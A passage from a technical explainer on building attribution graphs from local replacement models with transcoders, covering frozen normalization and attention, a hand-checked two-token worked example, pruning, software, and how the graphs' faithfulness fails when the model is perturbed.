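| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

Freezing the denominator improves the prediction even though the real denominator can change, because swapping two names probably changes the direction of the stream much more than its length. For example, if x goes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), its length stays at 5 and the normalized vector changes by (0.2, −0.2). The frozen rule predicts exactly that change, while the ordinary derivative predicts (0.224, −0.168).

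It is unclear how much of RelP's advantage comes from normalization. RelP also changes how slopes pass through the MLPs' activation functions, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the rules only in combination. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), slope-based estimates of activation patching were no better in versions of GPT-2 retrained to work without LayerNorm than in the originals. This is evidence against an earlier suggestion, cited by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, that LayerNorm is a main reason why slope-based estimates fail in the residual stream. The rule for activation functions may therefore account for much of the gain. A local replacement model does not need that rule, because its transcoder has already replaced the activation functions.

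### Influence through the length of the stream

Freezing the denominator hides any effect a feature has through the length of the stream. Suppose the stream in the earlier example has a third dimension, which the target feature does not read, and a third feature adds (0, 0, 12) to the stream. The stream becomes (3, 4, 12), its length rises from 5 to 13, and the target's preactivation falls from 1.4 to 7/13, or about 0.54. If the target's threshold is 1, the third feature makes it inactive.

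The attribution graph would give the third feature an edge of exactly zero. The edges from the other two features would be 0.23 and 0.31, and the graph wouldn't show why they are so small. The ordinary derivative is more informative here because it gives the third feature a contribution of −0.46. A researcher who suspects such an effect could calculate each feature's share of the stream's length from the recorded vectors, but the graph's edges don't include it.

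Entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, seem to adjust how confident a model is largely by changing the length of the final residual stream. A longer stream makes the final normalization denominator larger, which shrinks the contributions to all the logits. With only two possible tokens and logits of 4 and 2, the first token has a probability of 88%. Halving both logits lowers that to 73%. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that these neurons stop working when LayerNorm is removed. A transcoder feature that had the same effect could have almost no direct edges to the logits, so pruning might well remove it from the graph.

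The length of the stream also matters when a researcher removes part of a model. Later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects comes from the normalization factor alone. In the two-feature example, for instance, removing the first feature takes away its contribution of 0.6, but it also shortens the stream from 5 to 4, which raises the second feature's contribution from 0.8 to 1.0. The preactivation therefore falls by only 0.4, but it would fall by the full 0.6 if the denominator were frozen at 5.

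### Residual streams grow with depth

Normalization affects early and late features differently because the length of the residual stream grows exponentially across layers in many models. Ameisen and colleagues cite earlier observations of this growth in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and found it in their own 18-layer model. If the length grew by 5% per layer, the normalized size of a vector written once would fall to about 38% of its original value after 20 layers.

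The researchers who first reported the growth conjectured that it makes room for new information. A layer can cancel old information by writing its negative, or it can write new information at a larger size, so that the old information makes up less of the normalized vector. In an attribution graph, cancellation appears as a negative edge from a particular feature. Writing new information at a larger size instead weakens the old features' edges, and no edge links this weakening to the features that caused it.

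The model has to amplify information repeatedly for it to keep its weight in later layers that use it. This helps explain the chains of similar features in graphs built with per-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the repeated amplification with a single feature, so its graphs show the amplification less clearly.

### Models with additional normalization

Some models, such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, also apply RMSNorm to the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for computing attribution graphs, supports both families. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which uses this library, describes the general procedure as freezing the denominators of any layer normalization terms.

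When a norm follows an attention part, freezing its denominator means dividing every head's output by the same recorded number. The heads' contributions still add up, but a head can also enlarge their combined output and so shrink what the other heads add, and the graph omits this effect.

When a norm follows an MLP, the transcoder can predict the MLP's output either before or after the norm. If it predicts the output before the norm, the frozen denominator becomes a constant factor on every vector that features write at that layer. If it predicts the output after the norm, the transcoder replaces the norm too, so there is no denominator to freeze. However, the transcoder then also has to learn the rescaling, and any mistakes it makes go into the error term. Both arrangements keep the edges linear and reproduce the original output on the chosen prompt.

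Qwen-3 and Gemma 3 also normalize the query and key vectors inside each attention head. An attribution graph needs no extra step for this, because these norms only affect the attention scores, and the frozen attention pattern already includes their effect.

Another option is to remove the denominators from the model itself. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* does this for all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the denominators with constant average values, one group of norms at a time, while training continues on the original kind of data. The procedure worked unchanged on the two smaller sizes but had to be modified for the two larger ones because their gradients exploded. The project's summary calls freezing "an imperfect approximation" in ordinary models, whereas in the retrained models contributions to the logits are exact without it. But the retrained models differ from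 the originals and have lost at least one mechanism the originals used, the entropy neurons.

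## Assembling the model for one prompt: procedure and worked example

Building a local replacement model requires a prompt, the original model and a transcoder already trained for that model. No further training is needed.

1. Run the original model once on the prompt. At every layer and position, record the attention patterns, the normalization denominators, and the input and output of the MLP.
2. Feed the recorded MLP inputs to the transcoder's encoders to get every feature's preactivation and activation. The features with nonzero activations become nodes of the graph.
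3. Apply the decoders to these activations to get the predicted MLP output ŷ(l, c) for each layer l and position c.
4. Subtract each prediction from the recorded output y(l, c). The difference is the error term e(l, c).
5. Rebuild the model. Keep the original's embeddings, OV circuits and unembedding. Put the recorded pattern in place of each softmax, the recorded number in place of each denominator, and the transcoder plus its error term in place of each MLP.

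All the encoders can run in parallel in step 2 because their inputs are recorded vectors that don't depend on predictions from earlier layers.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the local replacement model as one very large fully connected network that spans all the tokens. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for their 18-layer model has 88 active features per token, so a 12-token prompt has about 1,056 feature nodes, plus 12 token nodes, 204 error nodes and a few output logit nodes.

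### Why every value matches

On the chosen prompt, the rebuilt model's residual stream equals the original's at every position after every layer. The proof is by induction over layers.

Before layer 1, both streams contain only the token embeddings, so they agree. Suppose they agree at every position up to the start of layer l. The attention heads of layer l then read the same vectors in both models. The rebuilt model divides these vectors by the recorded denominators, which the original computed from the same vectors. It applies the same OV circuits and the recorded attention weights, so its attention output matches the original's.

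The MLP's input therefore also matches. Every encoder in layers 1 to l has now read the vector it was given in step 2, so every feature has its recorded activation, and the decoders produce exactly ŷ(l, c). Adding the error term gives

```
ŷ(l, c) + e(l, c)  =  ŷ(l, c) + y(l, c) − ŷ(l, c)  =  y(l, c)
```

which is the original MLP's output. Both models add the same vectors to the stream, so the streams still agree at the start of layer l + 1. After the last layer, the final denominator and the unembedding are also the same, and so are the logits.

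With a CLT, the proof requires the streams to agree at all earlier layers, not just the previous one, because features from every earlier layer contribute to ŷ(l, c). The proof does not depend on token order, so it also holds for models in which a position can attend to later ones.

### Edges and the sum they form

An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

```
A(s→t)  =  a_s · w(s→t)

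w(s→t)  =  sum over layers l from l_s to l_t − 1 of   d_s(l) · J(l) · enc_t
```

Here a_s is the source's activation, and l_s and l_t are the layers at which the source and target read. The vector d_s(l) is the source's contribution to the MLP output of layer l per unit of activation, and enc_t is the target's encoder vector. J(l) is the linear map from the source's position after the MLP of layer l to the target's input, summed over all paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

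The sum stops at l_t − 1 because the target reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP adds to it. A CLT feature may also write to layer l_t and later layers, but those vectors are added after the target reads the stream, so they don't affect it. A token or error node has only one vector, its embedding or error term, and no activation to multiply by.

The vector that a target reads is a sum of everything written earlier, each part carried forward by a linear map. Taking the dot product with the encoder vector splits the preactivation h_t in the same way:

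```
h_t  =  sum over sources s of  A(s→t)  +  b_t
```

The constant b_t contains every contribution that doesn't come from a source. The CLT formulas of Ameisen and colleagues include no biases, but many other transcoders have them. *DifFRACT* lists everything b_t contains for its image generator, including the transcoder's encoder and decoder biases and the constants that attention layers add. The paper keeps decoder biases out of the error terms, where they could also go, so that the size of an error term reflects only what the transcoder failed to predict.

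Ameisen and colleagues print this sum with w(s→t) where A(s→t) should be, which leaves out the activations. This is evidently a slip, because the same sentence describes the preactivation as the sum of the incoming edges, and they define an edge as activation times weight. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* includes the activations but omits the constant, even though its transcoders have biases.

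The sum gives the preactivation, which is defined whether or not the feature passes its threshold. *DifFRACT* notes that one can therefore also decompose an inactive feature, for example to see which inputs kept it below the threshold.

### A model small enough to check by hand

The worked example uses an invented model with a two-dimensional residual stream and a prompt of two tokens, A and B. Layer 1 has one attention head and an MLP, and layer 2 has only an MLP. The model divides the stream by its Euclidean length before each MLP and before the final read-out. The head reads the stream without normalization to keep the arithmetic short.

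Token A has the embedding (4, 0) and token B has (0, 4). At position B, the head attends to A with weight 0.75 and to B with weight 0.25. Its OV circuit keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. The head therefore contributes 0.75 · (4, 0) = (3, 0) from A and zero from B. Running the original model gives the following record at position B.

| Stage | Added to the stream | Stream afterwards | Length |
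|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of B | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 4 |
| Attention head | (3, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| MLP 1 | (5, 2) | (8, 6) | 10 |
| MLP 2 | (4, 3) | (12, 9) | 15 |

The logit of interest has the read-out vector (15, 0), so it equals 15 · 12/15 = 12.

The transcoder has two active features at this position. Feature f1 reads at layer 1, with encoder vector (5, 0) and threshold 1. The normalized stream there is (0.6, 0.8), so the preactivation of f1 is 3. This exceeds the threshold, so the activation is also 3. The decoder vectors of f1 are (1.5, 0.5) for layer 1 and (0, 1) for layer 2, so it writes (4.5, 1.5) to the first MLP output and (0, 3) to the second. The true output of MLP 1 is (5, 2), so the error is (5, 2) − (4.5, 1.5) = (0.5, 0.5).

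Feature f2 reads at layer 2, with encoder vector (10, −5) and threshold 2. The normalized stream is now (0.8, 0.6), so the preactivation is 8 − 3 = 5, which is above the threshold. With the decoder vector (1, 0), f2 writes (5, 0). Together with the (0, 3) from f1, the transcoder predicts (5, 3) for MLP 2. The true output is (4, 3), so the error is (−1, 0).

The rebuilt model adds these pieces up:

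```
(3, 4) + (4.5, 1.5) + (0.5, 0.5)            =  (8, 6)
(8, 6) + (0, 3) + (5, 0) + (−1, 0)          =  (12, 9)
logit  =  (15, 0) · (12, 9) / 15            =  12
```

Every value matches the original. The calculation uses the MLPs' recorded outputs but nothing about how the MLPs produced them.

The replacement model has no error terms and computes its own denominators, so its result is different. Its stream after layer 1 is (7.5, 5.5), with a length of about 9.30 instead of 10. Feature f2 then has an activation of 5.11, and the logit is about 12.44.

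### The edges of the small model

Since f2 reads the stream after division by 10, its four inputs contribute

```
token A:        (3, 0)     · (10, −5) / 10   =   3
token B:        (0, 4)     · (10, −5) / 10   =  −2
feature f1:     (4.5, 1.5) · (10, −5) / 10   =   3.75
error, MLP 1:   (0.5, 0.5) · (10, −5) / 10   =   0.25

------

5
```

The weight from f1 to f2 is 1.25, and multiplying it by f1's activation of 3 gives the edge of 3.75. Adding weights instead of edges, as in the misprinted formula, would give a total of 2.5, half the true preactivation.

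The complete graph has three targets, the two features and the logit.

| Source | Edge to f1 | Edge to f2 | Edge to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Token B | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Feature f1 | – | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Feature f2 | – | – | 5 |
| Error, MLP 1 | – | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Error, MLP 2 | – | – | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 12 |

The vector (0, 3) that f1 writes to layer 2 does not affect any edge, because f2 reads its input before the vector is added and the second coordinate of the logit's read-out vector is zero. If f1 wrote only to its own layer, as a per-layer transcoder (PLT) feature does, the prediction for MLP 2 would be (5, 0) and the error would grow from (−1, 0) to (−1, 3). The logit would still be 12, and all the edges in the table would stay the same.

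Direct edges understate token A's contribution to the logit because A also acts through both features. The activation of f2 equals the sum of its inputs, so its edge of 5 can be split into 3 from A, −2 from B, 3.75 from f1 and 0.25 from the first error. Feature f1 then accounts for 4.5 + 3.75 = 8.25, all of which comes from A because A is its only input. Token A's total is therefore 14.25, made up of 3 directly, 3 through f2 alone and 8.25 through f1. Token B contributes −2 and the two errors together −0.25, so the sum is again 12. This calculation assumes that both features stay above their thresholds. *DifFRACT* describes its local replacement model as linear, apart from constants, only for a fixed set of active features.

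### One backward pass per target

Ameisen and colleagues compute all the edges into a target with one backward pass through the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of the Qwen-3 models, describes the steps. The pass starts from the target's encoder vector, placed at the point where the target reads, and yields a gradient vector at every earlier layer and position. The edge from a source is the dot product of what the source wrote at a given layer and position with the gradient there.

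For f2 in the small model, the pass starts with (10, −5). Dividing by the frozen denominator gives (1, −0.5), the gradient at the output of MLP 1. Its dot product with f1's (4.5, 1.5) is 3.75, and with the error (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.25. The gradient reaches token A by going back through the head, which keeps only the first coordinate and multiplies it by 0.75. The result is (0.75, 0), whose dot product with the embedding (4, 0) is 3. At token B's embedding, the gradient is (1.25, −0.5), because B reaches f2 through both the residual stream and the head. Its dot product with the embedding (0, 4) is −2.

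The rebuilt model doesn't have to run for this pass. Its residual stream on the chosen prompt is identical to the original's, and the pass treats MLP outputs as constants, so it doesn't matter whether an MLP or a transcoder produced them. *DifFRACT* describes a tracing mode, which returns recorded MLP outputs, and a validation mode, which runs the transcoders forward to check that the rebuilt model reproduces the original. In tracing mode, most transcoder weights don't have to be in GPU memory.

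A logit node works like a feature node, but with its unembedding vector in place of an encoder vector. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* first subtracts the average of all unembedding vectors from it. This removes from the graph any influence that shifts every logit equally. Such a shift doesn't change the model's probabilities.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of active features, since each one needs its own pass. The 12-token example would take over a thousand passes. The number of possible edges grows faster, roughly with the square of the number of features, and Ameisen and colleagues report millions of edges even for short prompts. To save computation, they sometimes start from the logits and use a queue to process the features with the greatest estimated influence first.

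### Influence and pruning

To decide what to keep in a readable graph, Ameisen and colleagues use the same path strengths as for the replacement score. In the small model, the edges into the logit have a total size of 14, ignoring signs, and those into f2 a total size of 9. Token A reaches the logit by four paths:

```
A → logit              3/14                       =  0.214
A → f1 → logit         3/3 · 4.5/14               =  0.321
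A → f2 → logit         3/9 · 5/14                 =  0.119
A → f1 → f2 → logit    3/3 · 3.75/9 · 5/14        =  0.149

------

0.804
```

(The column adds up to 0.803 because of rounding.) Token B reaches it only through f2, with a strength of 0.079. The replacement score is therefore 0.88, and the completeness score is 0.94.

Real graphs have far too many paths to list. If M is the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over all paths is

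```
M + M² + M³ + ...  =  (I − M)⁻¹ − I
```

where M² contains the two-step paths, M³ the three-step paths and so on. The series ends because edges only lead to later layers. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and only about one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand, so the boundary between what appears in a graph and what does not is partly a matter of taste.

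After pruning, the remaining edges into a feature also no longer add up to the exact total. Removing token B from the small graph, for example, would change the sum of the edges into f2 from 5 to 7.

### Software for language models

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* carries out this procedure given the name of a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. Its central object, confusingly named ReplacementModel, bundles the original model with its transcoders. When the library computes a graph, it freezes attention and normalization denominators and adds error nodes. The output is a matrix of direct effects among all nodes.

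By default, the library chooses the most likely next tokens that together have 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens, and computes edges into their logits. Users can choose another target, such as the difference between two logits. This difference is often better for learning why a model gave one answer a higher logit than another, since influences that raise both logits equally cancel out.

Memory is the main obstacle, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself. The library leaves the decoders on disk until it uses them, which keeps memory use close to that of the original model. Gemma 2 2B fits on a GPU with about 15 gigabytes of memory. For people without one, the website Neuronpedia runs the library for two smaller models.

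A package page for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer*, published from a third party's copy of the code, lists these ready-made transcoders:

| Original model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes, in two sizes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | no |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | yes | no |
| GPT-OSS 20B | no | yes |

Apart from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the list has CLTs only for models of up to 2 billion parameters. People who study larger open models therefore mostly use PLTs, which produce longer paths. People who train their own CLT can use it with the library, as Draye and colleagues do in CLT-Forge.

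With PLTs, each source writes to a single layer, so the edge formula uses one decoder vector instead of a sum over layers. The rest of the procedure is the same. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used PLTs with 163,840 features per layer to study how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a noun they haven't written yet. It limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Once the transcoders were trained, computing a graph took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

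### Images as input

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the PLT version to Gemma 3 4B, which answers questions about images. A separate vision encoder first turns an image into 256 vectors, which the language model processes like token embeddings. Existing transcoders had been trained only on text, so the researchers trained a new one for each of the 34 layers on a mixture of text, captioned images and questions about images.

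Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions. An edge can therefore run from a later image token to an earlier one, which is impossible between text tokens. The only change needed is to include sources at those later positions in the preactivation sum.

The vision encoder lies outside the local replacement model, so a path traced back to the image ends at one of the 256 vectors. The graph doesn't show what an image vector represents, whereas a text token is a known word. The researchers estimated what the vectors represent from maps of where the vision encoder's attention was concentrated, but these maps show only a region of the image, not what the encoder extracted from it.

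### Images as output

*DifFRACT* applies the construction to FLUX.1[schnell], which produces an image by removing noise from a random starting pattern in four steps. The model has one residual stream for the image, with 1,024 positions, and one for the text prompt, with 512. In the blocks studied, the two streams have separate MLPs and interact only through a shared attention layer. Freezing the attention pattern makes this layer linear in both streams at once, so the graph includes edges between text and image features in both directions with no special treatment.

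FLUX.1 also scales and shifts its vectors by amounts that depend on the denoising step and on a summary of the prompt. These amounts are constant within one step. The scaling factors multiply the edges, and the shifts go into the constant b_t. A local replacement model therefore applies to one prompt at one denoising step.

The paper adds an error term for attention, which versions for language models do not normally have. In exact arithmetic this term would be zero, because the recorded patterns and the original value vectors reproduce the attention output. In practice, the original model's optimized attention code adds numbers in a different order from the code that recomputes the output, so the two results round differently. The attention error stores only this small difference.

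Even so, the match is exact only up to rounding. Rounding errors build up from block to block and can become noticeable in a model that feeds its output back into itself. For 512 prompts, the paper used the local replacement model in one denoising step and the original in the other three, then compared the final output, before conversion to pixels, with the original model's. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, averaged 0.985 when the substitution was in the first step and 1.0000 when it was in the last. The paper attributes this difference to later steps amplifying small errors. When transcoders replaced the MLPs in all four steps without any correction, the average was 0.784.

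The graphs also have a different endpoint. The transcoders cover the first 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks and the rebuilt model runs the other 41 unchanged, so each graph explains the preactivation of one chosen feature at one position instead of the finished image. To explain why the image contains a red house, for example, the researcher has to pick a feature that matters for the house.

With about 1,500 positions, a full graph would take too much compute, so *DifFRACT* stops after at most 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100 chip. It groups the features it has not traced back as "truncation errors", separate from the transcoder's errors. If truncation errors dominate a graph, more passes would help, but large transcoder errors require a better transcoder. *DifFRACT* then adds up each feature's edges over all positions, which reduces the number of nodes about twelvefold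 for image features. This keeps the total but can hide opposing effects. For example, a feature that contributes 2 at one position and −2 at another gets an edge of zero. *DifFRACT* therefore also stores a map of where each feature was active.

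## What the exact match guarantees and how it fails under perturbation

On the recorded prompt, the local replacement model reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits. The edges into each feature, plus a constant, sum exactly to that feature's preactivation. Both hold regardless of the transcoder's quality.

The sum is exact only while the graph keeps all its edges. *DifFRACT* measured how far off the sum was in 86 graphs for its image generator. Its software discards edges smaller than 0.001, and across about 1,500 positions the discarded edges add up. The sum of the remaining edges differed from the true total by a median of 6.5% for image features and 4.2% for text features, and pruning raised the medians to 10.9% and 8.3%. Rounding contributed little, since more precise arithmetic changed the difference by at most 0.35 percentage points in the four graphs tested.

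The total can also match exactly when much of it is unexplained. In the same graphs, features supplied an average of 84% of a text feature's preactivation but only 46% of an image feature's. Error nodes supplied another 30% for image features. *DifFRACT* advises reading an image graph as explaining roughly half of its target.

### The match holds for any transcoder

Even a transcoder that always outputs zero gives an exact match, because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder misses. In the two-token model of the worked example, the error terms would then be (5, 2) and (4, 3). The logit would still be 12, with 3 from token A, 5 from the first error and 4 from the second. The replacement score would fall from 0.88 to 0.25, and readers could learn nothing about the MLPs from the graph.

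The local replacement model still matches the original model exactly when its transcoder is misleading. Suppose the vector that feature f1 writes to layer 1 had the wrong sign, so that f1 wrote (−4.5, −1.5) instead of (4.5, 1.5). The first error term would grow to (9.5, 3.5) to compensate. Feature f2 would then receive 3 and −2 from the tokens, −3.75 from f1 and 7.75 from the error, which still add up to 5. The graph would wrongly show f1 inhibiting f2, and the only sign of the problem would be an unusually large edge from an error node.

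*Circuit-Diff* (2026) used MEMIT, a method for editing facts stored in a language model's weights, to change a single fact. It then built graphs for the edited model with a real cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained before the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 over 20 trials, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about other facts, neither score changed much.

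The match stays exact after researchers edit the model, because they compute the error terms from the edited model's own run. *Circuit-Diff* attributes the gap between the two scores to error nodes absorbing what the CLT could no longer model. Further training the CLT on the edited model's activations on general text did not restore the replacement score. Checking only that the logits matched would not have revealed that the CLT was out of date.

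### Four ways to lose the match

Like a Taylor approximation, the local replacement model is built around one point, the recorded run. If a researcher suppresses a feature or adds a vector to the residual stream, the replacement model can behave differently from the original because of thresholds, normalization denominators, attention patterns or error terms.

A perturbation can push a feature's preactivation across its threshold. The local replacement model applies the threshold, so the feature switches on or off, but the attribution graph covers only features that were active on the original prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves out the "can't answer" features because they are inactive, even though suppressing the "known" features might switch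 them on. *DifFRACT* argues that the effects of perturbing the local replacement model agree with the graph by definition, but this is true only if no feature crosses its threshold.

Most perturbations change the length of the residual stream vector. The original model's normalization then divides by the new length, while the local replacement model still divides by the recorded one.

Frozen attention patterns become outdated in the same way. In the "Aunt Sally" example, weakening the features that attention heads match on made the original model stop repeating the name. In a local replacement model, the heads would keep reading from "Sally" with the same attention weights as before.

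The error terms should change as well. If a perturbation changes the input of an MLP, the MLP's output goes from y to some new vector y', and the transcoder's prediction goes from ŷ to ŷ'. The correct error would now be y' − ŷ', but the local replacement model still adds y − ŷ. The two models therefore change their MLP outputs by

```
original model:             y' − y
local replacement model:    (ŷ' + y − ŷ) − y  =  ŷ' − ŷ
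```

The error term cancels out of the second line, so it can't help the local replacement model respond correctly to a perturbation. A transcoder that always outputs zero gives ŷ' − ŷ = 0, so the replaced MLP's output never changes. Perturbation can therefore distinguish a useful transcoder from a useless one, even though both give an exact match on the recorded prompt.

### Switching off one feature in the small model

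The two-token model shows how much the frozen numbers can matter. Setting f1 to 0 removes everything it writes, and the stream after layer 1 becomes (3.5, 4.5) instead of (8, 6). With the recorded denominator of 10, the preactivation of f2 is

```
(3.5, 4.5) · (10, −5) / 10  =  1.25
```

This is below the threshold of 2, so f2 switches off. Only the second error term, (−1, 0), is left to add, which makes the final stream (2.5, 4.5). Dividing by the recorded 15 gives a logit of 2.5.

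If the model recomputes its denominators, the length after layer 1 is about 5.70. The preactivation of f2 is 12.5 / 5.70, or about 2.19, so f2 stays on. The final stream is about (4.69, 4.5), with a length of 6.50, and the logit is about 10.8. Removing the feature therefore lowers the logit by 1.2 when the denominators are recomputed, compared with 9.5 when they are frozen.

The graph alone gives a third value for the logit, 3.75, because it assigns f1 a total contribution of 8.25. The local replacement model's logit is 1.25 lower because the remaining input to f2 no longer reaches the threshold.

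Smaller changes to f1 give these results:

| Activation of f1 | f2, frozen | Logit, frozen | f2, recomputed | Logit, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (recorded) | 5 | 12.0 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 2.7 | 4.63 | 11.2 | 4.84 | 12.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.13 | 7.9 | 4.01 | 11.9 |
| 0 | 0 (preactivation 1.25) | 2.5 | 2.19 | 10.8 |

Even a 10% reduction in f1 lowers the frozen logit by about 0.8 but the recomputed logit by only 0.003. A first-order Taylor approximation would be accurate for such a small change. This example is extreme because f1 alone supplies 45% of the stream's length after layer 1. In a real model, thousands of contributions make up that length, so removing one usually changes the normalization denominator much less.

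Neither version gives the original model's output, because both keep the old error terms. The original MLP 2 would now receive a normalized vector of about (0.61, 0.79) instead of (0.8, 0.6), and the worked example doesn't specify its output for that input. If it returned (3, 1), the correct error would be (0.81, 1) instead of (−1, 0), because the transcoder predicts (2.19, 0) with recomputed denominators. The logit would then be about 11.5. Stale attention doesn't contribute to the mismatch in this example because the only attention head comes before f1.

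### Perturbing both models side by side

Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to their 18-layer model and to its local replacement model, at a single token position, and recorded how the activations in each later layer differed from the unperturbed run. Features that had been inactive could become active in the local replacement model. If the two models compute in the same way, the perturbation should change their activations in similar ways.

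They used three kinds of perturbation:

- adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream;
- adding a random direction to the residual stream;
- changing the activation of a feature in an earlier layer.

They consider changing an earlier feature the most realistic perturbation. A random direction may fall in dimensions the model hardly uses, while the replacement model is most sensitive to changes along encoder vectors.

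Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two changes, while the normalized squared error also compares their sizes. One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. In a more detailed breakdown for the CLT with 10 million features, the cosine similarity was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation.

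These two averages are consistent with the two models' changes having equal length. If the error is relative to the size of the original model's change, a cosine similarity of 0.8 between changes of equal length gives a normalized error of 2 − 2 · 0.8 = 0.4. One layer on, the local replacement model may therefore get the size of the change about right and its direction wrong by about 37 degrees. This is far better than chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But some of the agreement may be automatic, because the residual stream carries a perturbation forward unchanged in both models.

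The discrepancies grow considerably over the following layers. The predicted direction of the change becomes less accurate gradually, while Ameisen and colleagues call the effect on its size potentially "catastrophically detrimental". They suspect the frozen denominators, which can't grow to dampen a perturbation that lengthens the stream. If the local replacement model overstated a change by 10% in every layer, the change would be 2.6 times its correct size after ten layers. Its direction could still be roughly right. In the two-token model, switching off f1 changes the final stream by (−9.5, −4.5) with frozen denominators and by about (−7.3, −4.5) with recomputed ones, and the cosine similarity between the two changes is 0.99.

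Larger CLTs predicted the direction of the changes about as accurately as smaller ones, with signs of a slight decline, and their errors in magnitude were clearly worse. Yet they reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, which is a reason not to use reconstruction error as a stand-in for faithfulness. A larger CLT gives a graph with less influence from error nodes, but its local replacement model may predict the effects of an intervention less accurately.

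Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) predicted the direction of a perturbation's effects about as well as CLTs. Normalized error depends on the size of the perturbation, so to compare it the researchers scaled each perturbation of a layer 5 feature to change layer 6 by a fixed proportion. PLTs had lower error one layer later, but the errors of the largest set of PLTs grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLT may benefit from its shorter paths, which give errors fewer steps to build up. This difference is small compared with the advantage of CLTs in replacement scores, so the main reason to prefer CLTs is that their graphs are more complete and readable.

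All these comparisons froze the attention patterns in the original model too, so they measure the effects of stale denominators, stale error terms and transcoder mistakes, but not of stale attention. If the original model's attention patterns were free to change, the agreement would probably be lower, especially on prompts where attention is important.

### Why direct edges are nearly bound to be confirmed

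Researchers usually test an attribution graph by changing a few features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. In the Dallas example, they replace the "Texas" feature with one for California, and the model answers "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this check is partly independent of the transcoder, because the answer comes from the original model even though the features come from the transcoder. A transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur.

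The independence of the check depends on what the researcher measures. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and adding its vectors to the stream one layer at a time could count the same effect twice. If the feature's write to layer 2 helps produce the original output of layer 3, changing layer 2 already changes layer 3, and intervening on layer 3 would repeat that change. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute in advance what the MLP outputs there would be with the feature changed, and hold them at those values. After that range, the original model runs normally, except that its attention patterns stay frozen.

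Suppose a researcher uses this method to set f1 to 0 in layer 1 of the two-token model. This holds the output of MLP 1 at (5, 2) − (4.5, 1.5) = (0.5, 0.5), and f2 reads the resulting stream. With the recorded denominator, f2's preactivation falls from 5 to 1.25. The drop of 3.75 equals the edge from f1 to f2 because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. No MLP of the original model recomputes its output between f1 and f2.

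Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen, and are guaranteed to be confirmed when the patched range extends to the layer where the target feature reads. A successful test of a single edge therefore provides little evidence that the original model works as the graph depicts.

A perturbation tests the replacement model best when its effect has to pass through an MLP that the researcher has not fixed. According to the graph of the two-token model, switching off f1 weakens f2, and the weaker f2 then lowers the logit. The second step depends on how the original MLP 2 responds to the changed residual stream. If a graph shows a longer chain, in which feature A excites B, B excites C and C promotes a token, then inhibiting A weakens B more or less automatically, and only the effects on C and the token test the replacement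 model.

The choice of range limits what such a test can detect. In a long range, the fixed MLP outputs overwrite effects that would have developed inside it, while a short range leaves out much of what a CLT feature writes. An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features within the range after each change, so it includes these follow-on effects. But it encodes and decodes features repeatedly, which lets errors cascade, and it relies on the transcoder for the effects that the experiment is supposed to check.

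### Testing effects that take several steps

Several of Ameisen and colleagues' case studies pass the harder test. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two parallel paths to "basketball", one from features for Jordan and one from features for "sport". Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the paths are separate.

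Addition gave a more mixed result. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, its graph has one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the feature for a final 6 suppressed the later features for the last digit and left those for the size mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the feature for a final 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but this simple reading did not reliably predict the new digit.

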